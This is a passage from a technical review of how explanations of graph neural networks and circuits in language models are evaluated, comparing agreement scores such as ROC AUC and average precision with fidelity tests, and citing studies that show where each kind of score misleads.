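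Pooling can also raise the score of an explainer that can't distinguish motif edges from other edges within a graph. Suppose one graph has ten edges and another has 100, with six motif edges in each. An explainer scores every edge in the small graph 0.9 and every edge in the large one 0.1. ROC AUC is 0.5 within each graph but 0.73 for the pool, because the explainer gives higher scores to the graph with the larger share of motif edges.

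As the number of graphs grows, more of the pairs behind the pooled ROC AUC compare edges from different graphs. With two graphs of the same size and motif, half the pairs do. With 1,000 such graphs, 99.9% do, so the pooled ROC AUC mostly measures whether the explainer uses a consistent scale across graphs and depends little on the order of edges within any one graph.

Pooling does have an advantage for empty references, because edges from harmless molecules become extra negatives. Suppose graph 1 is pooled with a motif-free graph of 100 edges. ROC AUC stays at 1 if all of those edges score 0.2, but falls to 0.48 if they all score 0.95. B-XAIC's outlier test would pass the motif-free graph in both cases, because no edge stands out from the rest. The two methods therefore detect different faults, and the one that pooling reveals would matter to a user who applies a fixed cut-off.

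#### Which method papers use

Papers don't always state which method they use. Himmelhuber and colleagues report a mean and standard deviation for each type of node, so they evidently scored each explanation separately. Proszewska and colleagues object that ROC AUC is undefined when the reference is empty, which is a problem only when each molecule gets its own score. In the main text of the PGExplainer paper, Luo and colleagues name AUC as the measure but don't specify either method. The standard deviations they report don't show which one they used, because these were calculated over ten repeated runs of PGExplainer.

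The omission affects how to read their main result. PGExplainer's AUC on graph classification was up to 24.7% higher than the best competing method's, and Luo and colleagues credit its global view of the model. If the AUC was averaged over graphs, the gain must come from better rankings within graphs, but if it was pooled, some of the gain could come from PGExplainer's single shared network scoring different graphs more consistently.

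Averages over graphs can hide complete failures. Proszewska and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values for the atoms of small molecules, using the trained GIN. Across 100 molecules with a PAINS pattern, the mean ROC AUC was 0.77, but the lowest was 0.10, meaning that nearly all the pattern's atoms in that molecule ranked below the others. For indoles, the mean was 0.98 and the lowest was 0.82. Reporting the lowest score, or the share of graphs that score below 0.5, takes little space and shows the failures that a mean can hide.

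### Motifs of different sizes and Theorem 3

When graphs have motifs of different sizes, pooling also affects which improvements count most. A third theorem by McDermott and colleagues concerns this kind of situation. They asked whether choosing models by the area under the precision-recall curve could harm groups in which positives are rare, such as patients among whom a disease is rare.

Theorem 3 considers two groups in one pooled dataset, and again looks at mistakes that swapping neighbours would fix. As one group's base rate approaches zero and the other group stays the same, the mistake whose correction would raise the precision-recall area most lies entirely within the unchanged group with probability approaching 1.

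The proof has three steps:

1. By their second theorem, the most valuable swap is the one highest in the ranking.
2. The scores in the low-rate group must be calibrated, so that among items scored 0.3, for example, 30% are positive. Calibrated scores average out to the base rate, so the share of items above a score t can't exceed the base rate divided by t. At a base rate of 0.6%, at most 1.2% of the group can score above 0.5.
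3. As the base rate falls, the low-rate group disappears from the top of the ranking, which leaves only mistakes from the other group there.

The result therefore depends on calibration, an extreme difference in base rates, a single pooled ranking, and at least one mistake left to fix in the high-rate group. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that perfect calibration is a restrictive assumption.

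Their experiments suggest that the effect can appear at less extreme base rates. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and similar initial ROC AUCs, then repeatedly chose the best of several small random reorderings. Choosing by ROC AUC improved both groups, but choosing by the precision-recall area improved the 5% group and lowered the ROC AUC of the 1% group. On four real datasets, divided by sex and race, the results were mixed where the two base rates were close. The precision-recall area favoured the group with the higher base rate more as the ratio between the base rates grew, with a rank correlation of 0.905 over the eight comparisons.

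#### Applying the theorem to explanations

For explanations, the groups would be graphs with large motifs and graphs with small ones. Suppose two molecules have 30 bonds each, with 12 motif bonds in the first and two in the second. In both, an explainer ranks one wrong bond first and all the motif bonds immediately after it. It also gives every bond in the first molecule a higher score than any bond in the second. The table shows how much each measure rises when the wrong bond swaps places with the motif bond just below it.

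| Measure | Fix in the large-motif molecule | Fix in the small-motif molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, pooled | 0.0357 | 0.0009 |
| ROC AUC, pooled | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Average precision, mean of both molecules | 0.0208 | 0.1250 |
| ROC AUC, mean of both molecules | 0.0023 | 0.0089 |

The fix in the large-motif molecule raises pooled average precision about 38 times as much, the kind of preference that Theorem 3 describes. A developer who tunes an explainer on this score has little reason to improve it on small motifs.

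Pooled average precision favours whichever graphs have the highest scores, and these are the graphs with large motifs only if the explainer's scores rise with the base rate. The theorem doesn't establish that large motifs are always favoured, because importance scores are rarely calibrated. A mask value of 0.9 doesn't mean that an edge has a 90% chance of belonging to the motif. In the pooled example above, the edges of graph 1 have an average score of 0.62, although only 6% of them are in the house. If the explainer gave the small-motif molecule the higher scores instead, the small motif would have the larger gain, 0.0357 compared with 0.0002 for the large one.

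Averaging per graph removes the effect of different score scales, but it gives each graph equal weight, so a motif bond counts for more when the motif has only two bonds. The fix in the small-motif molecule therefore raises average precision six times as much as the other fix, and ROC AUC about four times as much. Only pooled ROC AUC rises equally for both fixes, but it depends mostly on comparisons between different graphs.

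Reporting results separately for small and large motifs keeps the comparison from depending on a single weighting. B-XAIC's separation of results by task only partly does this, because motif sizes can still vary widely within a task. Its PAINS patterns, for example, cover 34% of a molecule's atoms on average, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

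## Whether the reference explanation is what the model used

ROC AUC, average precision and recall all measure agreement with a reference explanation. Computing them doesn't involve running the model, so a wrong reference makes all three unreliable.

Suppose a GNN recognises the shoulder nodes of a house only by the roof triangle, which has three of the house's six edges. An explainer that scores those three edges 1 and the other 97 edges in the neighbourhood 0 correctly identifies what the model uses. Against the six-edge reference, however, its recall is 0.50, its ROC AUC is 0.75 and its average precision is 0.53. An explainer that always highlights the whole house, regardless of what the model uses, scores 1 on all three measures.

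### Smaller motifs that work as well as the house

Himmelhuber and colleagues tested whether a trained GNN used the house motif. They gave the GNN only part of a node's neighbourhood as input and measured the entropy of its prediction. Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on one class and high when it spreads the probability over several.

| Part of the graph the GNN sees | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
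|---|---|---|---|
| House motif | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Full neighbourhood | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For shoulder nodes, the model's predictions have slightly lower entropy with the full neighbourhood than with the house. The difference is only 0.03, and the averages are reported without standard deviations, so this is weak evidence against the house explanation. The result for top nodes is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because the house barely improves on a single node with no edges. The entropies are also high throughout. A value of 0.93 is equivalent to splitting probability evenly between about two classes if the unit is bits, or about two and a half if it is natural logarithms.

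In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Himmelhuber and colleagues tried several other subgraphs for left shoulder nodes. The house, the square and the triangle each led to the correct class in nearly all cases, with similarly low entropy. If the best explanation is the smallest one sufficient for the prediction, the usual reference for these nodes contains two or three unnecessary edges.

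A subgraph can be enough for a prediction without being exactly what the model used. For example, the GNN might respond to either the triangle or the square alone, but use both when the input contains a whole house.

Himmelhuber and colleagues propose a motif search that tries several candidate motifs around a node and uses the one with the best entropy and accuracy as the reference. The reference would then be specific to a model and class. But GNNExplainer also searches for a subgraph that gives low prediction entropy, so this reference would favour it over explainers with other objectives.

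### Models that don't need the motif

Faber and colleagues raised a broader objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises three of the pitfalls they found in the usual artificial datasets.

The reference explanation may not be what the model used, because a model can have a default answer. Every graph in BA-2motifs contains either a house or a ring, so a GNN could detect only houses and predict "ring" when there is none. No edge of the ring would then matter. An explainer that gave every edge the same score would be correct, but its ROC AUC against the reference would be 0.5.

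Trivial methods can also do well. Planted motifs lie close to the node being explained, so selecting its near neighbours can find them. Personalised PageRank can find them too. It scores each node by how often a random walk visits it, with the walk repeatedly restarting at the node being explained. Neither method uses the model. In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) compared many explainers and found that personalised PageRank performed best on the artificial benchmarks, while gradient methods did better on tasks with complex graph structure.

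Finally, a badly trained GNN may not have learned the motif, and the explainer then gets the blame for the model's failure.

Faber and colleagues built three new artificial datasets meant to avoid these problems and used them to test GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer and several gradient methods. They accept artificial data but object to treating a planted motif as the right answer without checking that the model needs it.

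### Removing the explanation, or keeping nothing else

Faithfulness tests avoid the reference by changing the input and watching the prediction. Let f(G) be the class the model predicts from the full neighbourhood G, let S be the explanation, and let N be the number of predictions tested. The indicator 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Amara and colleagues define two scores:

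- Fidelity plus = 1 − (1/N) × sum of 1[f(G without S) = f(G)]
- Fidelity minus = 1 − (1/N) × sum of 1[f(S alone) = f(G)]

Fidelity plus is the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed, so a high value means the explanations were necessary. Fidelity minus is the share that change when only the explanation is kept, so a low value means the explanations were sufficient. Other versions measure the change in the probability of the predicted class, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as a change of 0.40 even though the predicted class stays the same.

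Amara and colleagues also give versions for explaining the data instead of the model. These compare predictions with the true label y, so fidelity plus becomes the average of |1[f(G) = y] − 1[f(G without S) = y]|. This version misses the explanation's effect when removing S changes the prediction from one wrong class to another.

Fidelity minus, like recall, means little without the size of the explanation. *BAGEL* points out that the full input is also a faithful explanation, because keeping everything never changes the prediction.

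#### Label changes on BA-Shapes

Himmelhuber and colleagues ran the keep-only test on BA-Shapes. The model's label changed for 19% of GNNExplainer's cut-down subgraphs, 18% of PGExplainer's and 39% of CF-GNNExplainer's. CF-GNNExplainer's figure is higher partly because the method looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction, and those edges may not be enough to reproduce it.

With GNNExplainer's subgraphs cut to six edges, the label changed for 66% of top nodes. One in five house nodes is a top node. If the overall figure of 19% used the same cut-off and counted every house node once, the label changed for only about 7% of the other house nodes.

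Top nodes had the best agreement with the reference, on both PR AUC and recall at six edges, but two in three of GNNExplainer's finished explanations for these nodes lead the model to a different answer. Someone who read only the agreement scores would conclude that GNNExplainer explains top nodes best.

Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend checking whether each finished subgraph changes the label and, if it does, moving to the next-best explanation. This check takes little computation and is sensible for a user. In a benchmark, however, it would make fidelity minus look good simply because subgraphs that change the label had been discarded.

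### Cut-down graphs are unlike the training data

A changed label does not prove that the explanation was wrong. The GNN was trained on houses attached to a large graph, so six edges on their own may be unlike anything in its training data. Its prediction for such an input may be weak evidence of how it processed the original.

The opposite error is also possible. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, describe a molecule that a GNN correctly labels mutagenic because of an amino group. Given only a non-mutagenic carbon–chlorine fragment of that molecule, the GNN still predicts "mutagenic", so the keep-only test would rate the fragment a perfect explanation.

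The paper ranks six explainers by recall and by a removal-based score on four datasets. Of the 15 pairs of explainers, the two measures put 11 in the same order on BA3, ten on TR3, 11 on a mutagenicity dataset and only five on graphs made from handwritten digits. The paper reports these shares as Kendall correlations of 0.73, 0.67, 0.73 and 0.33. A standard Kendall correlation subtracts the pairs in the wrong order, which would make the last one −0.33. If recall is right, the removal-based score ordered the explainers worse than chance on the digit graphs.

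Fang and colleagues propose a gentler test, which keeps the explanation fixed and repeatedly changes other edges at random. It averages the resulting predictions, giving more weight to altered graphs that resemble the training data. On every dataset, this score orders 14 or 15 of the 15 pairs the same way recall does. A simpler version, which drops the weighting and changes only a few edges at a time, agrees with recall on 12 to 14 pairs.

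Fang and colleagues judge their faithfulness score by its agreement with a reference explanation, but they acknowledge that the reference may not exactly match how the model decides. If the reference is wrong, a faithfulness test that works should disagree with it.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* has the same difficulty. It reports high positive correlations between a combined score for necessity and sufficiency and the usual F1 and accuracy scores on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and MUTAG, and uses them to justify trusting the combined score where no reference exists. These correlations are evidence against the idea that the two kinds of test routinely conflict. But the digit graphs show that the rankings can diverge widely on another dataset, and without a reference there is no way to check whether they do.

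### Faithfulness scores that miss bad explanations

Removing the whole explanation can also fail to show that it contains irrelevant edges. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a one-layer GNN and a row of nodes, where only the nearest neighbour can affect the prediction for the first node. With 11 nodes in the row, an explanation might contain the one edge that matters or all ten. Removing either explanation cuts the first node off from its neighbour, so fidelity plus is the same for both. Precision against the correct reference would be 1 for the short explanation and 0.10 for the long one.

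Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation, so that padding it with irrelevant edges lowers the chance of deleting an important one. They tested this on GSAT, a GNN that produces its own explanations. When they enlarged the explanations from the top 30% of the graph to the top 90%, the new score fell from 54 to 34, while a version of fidelity plus that deletes random edges rose from 18 to 21.

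Azzolin and colleagues also proved that, for some models and graphs, two ways of altering the input can give faithfulness scores at opposite ends of the scale. A paper that reports "faithfulness" therefore needs to state what it removed and how it measured the change.

#### A test with known bad explanations

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies self-explaining GNNs, in which one part of the network selects a subgraph and another predicts from it. This design might seem to make the explanations faithful automatically.

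Their counterexample uses graphs of red and blue nodes, and the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the answer. The first part of the network can count the colours, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The second part only needs the colour of the selected node to give the answer. The model is always right, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node.

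On four datasets, Azzolin and colleagues trained three kinds of self-explaining GNN to give irrelevant explanations like these, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. They measured how many of the explanations each faithfulness test rejected, allowing up to 50 altered inputs per explanation. A perfect test would reject them all. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest result among the three models.

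| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits | MUTAG | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Remove the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Delete random edges outside it | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Replace the rest with part of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

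Each older test makes one kind of change, and some explanations survive that change. For example, deleting edges doesn't affect a model that only counts colours. The Extension Sufficiency Test, which the paper introduces, keeps the explanation and adds back different parts of the original graph. It rejects the explanation if any of these combinations changes the prediction.

It does better overall but still passes about half the bad explanations on two of the datasets. It can also reject a good explanation because one of the combinations is unlike the model's training data, and it cannot detect irrelevant parts in an explanation that contains everything relevant.

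Ordinary training also produced bad explanations. One model classified digits with 87% accuracy while highlighting background pixels. Its ROC AUC against the pixels of the digit was 0.43, and the new faithfulness test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On the same task, GSAT had a ROC AUC of 0.83 and a rejection rate of 2.4%, so both the reference and the test indicate that the first model's explanations are less trustworthy.

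The reference explanation need not match what the model used. In a further experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained models whose explanations closely matched what people expected but left out attributes the models also relied on. Comparing these explanations with a reference could not have revealed the omission. A low rejection rate can also mislead. GSAT's was zero on sentences because it returned the whole sentence as its explanation.

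### Circuits that behave well with the wrong edges

Circuits in language models allow a cleaner comparison, because InterpBench's circuits are known by construction. Besides the edge-recovery results told earlier, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports two scores based on behaviour. For each of ten circuit sizes, it keeps the circuit's edges, replaces the signals on all the others with those from a corrupted prompt, and measures how much of the model's behaviour survives. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. Plotting these values against the share of edges kept gives a faithfulness curve, from which come two areas:

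- Circuit performance ratio = the area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better)
- Circuit–model distance = the area between the faithfulness curve and a flat line at 1 (lower is better)

The table gives means over the 16 test cases.

| Method | Average precision | Circuit–model distance | Circuit performance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 0.054 | 0.945 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.043 | 0.956 |
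| PGExplainer adaptation | 0.553 | 0.105 | 0.894 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.509 | 0.047 | 0.952 |
| Graph learning | 0.489 | 0.179 | 0.820 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 0.168 | 0.831 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.352 | 0.138 | 0.861 |

Edge-wise Subnetwork Probing and graph learning recover the known edges about equally well. Their average precisions differ by 0.020, which is less than the 0.041 by which graph learning's varies between training runs. But graph learning's circuit–model distance is almost four times that of edge-wise Subnetwork Probing. The component version of Subnetwork Probing has the worst average precision in the table but preserves behaviour better than graph learning or EAP.

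The training goals explain much of this. Subnetwork Probing is trained to find masks that preserve the model's behaviour, which is close to what circuit–model distance measures, while graph learning is trained to reproduce known circuits. The paper notes that a subgraph can preserve behaviour without containing the known edges, and suggests training on both goals.

In every row, the two behavioural scores add up to 0.999, the width of the plot, which runs from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The scores therefore carry the same information here. They would not if a circuit outperformed the full model, as it might by leaving out the "negative" heads that push against the right answer. The performance ratio and the distance would then both increase.

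Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits, because half the width of the plot lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. A method that preserved none of the behaviour up to 10% of the edges and all of it from 20% would have a distance of only about 0.15. Graph learning's distance is worse, at 0.179, so its circuits probably still lose some behaviour at sizes where they contain nearly all the known edges.

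### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In an October 2026 study, Geng and colleagues tested whether a better faithfulness score at least indicates a circuit that behaves better. They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of edges or, in one task, the same number of attention heads. They scored each circuit by the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's on 100 prompts, and measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. (In the year-completion task, they counted any valid later year.) A pair is misranked when the circuit with the lower divergence does worse on the new prompts.

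They first made circuits by hand, by swapping some edges of a known circuit for others. Replacing the outside signals with signals from other prompts, known as resampling, caused misranking in all 14 tasks, at rates from 0.7% to 16.3%. Replacing them with zeros caused much more misranking on some tasks. On the year task, the rate was 53.4% with zeros, compared with 4.4% with resampling, and the preferred circuit was on average 26 percentage points worse.

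They then compared circuits that automated methods had found for four tasks in ordinary pretrained models.

| Method | Pairs misranked, resampling | Average loss, resampling | Pairs misranked, zeros | Average loss, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

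Under resampling, the losses are small on average, so many of these mistakes are between circuits of nearly equal quality. Some disagreement is also expected, because a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer, while a large change can leave a clear answer unchanged. The failures under zero replacement are harder to explain in these ways.

Geng and colleagues suspected that the misrankings came from the replaced signals, which put the circuit in conditions that never occur in the full model. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that made the better circuit score higher, including on new prompts. The search could try up to 50 sets per pair, which made success more likely, but in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough. The cut-down graphs have the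 same problem, in a different kind of network.

Their measure of quality is itself behavioural. As they say, a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering the mechanism behind them.

The study also casts doubt on one hand-made reference, the published circuit for completing Python documentation. That circuit gave the full model's answer on only 34% of new prompts, while circuits of the same size from ACDC and edge-wise Subnetwork Probing averaged 36% and 37%.

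### More than one correct circuit

Even a sound reference explanation may not be the only sound one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on a task in which a language model copies a word from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

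The circuits had different edges, but they worked about equally well on common and rare words. The edges that most word groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The extra edges seem to depend on which redundant routes ACDC kept. If one of these circuits were the reference, the others would score lower on precision and recall because of edges that make no difference to the behaviour.

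Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a common shortcut hides this. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Keeping these extra edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit can pass a faithfulness test because of edges the explanation doesn't contain.

### Testing the reference first

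A faithfulness test can reveal that a prediction depends on something outside the explanation, even if nobody thought to include it in a reference, whereas agreement scores cannot. Agreement scores can show which edges are wrong or missing without running the model on unusual inputs, and precision penalises unnecessary edges that fidelity plus overlooks. But they do this only if the reference is right for that model.

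Researchers who have a reference can therefore run the faithfulness tests on it before they score any explainer. If removing the house leaves the prediction unchanged, the GNN doesn't need the house, and low recall doesn't mean the explainer failed. If the triangle alone gives the same prediction as the house, the triangle should also count as a valid answer. If keeping only the house changes the prediction, either the GNN uses something else or the isolated house is too unlike the GNN's training data. Adding back parts of the surrounding graph helps to tell which.
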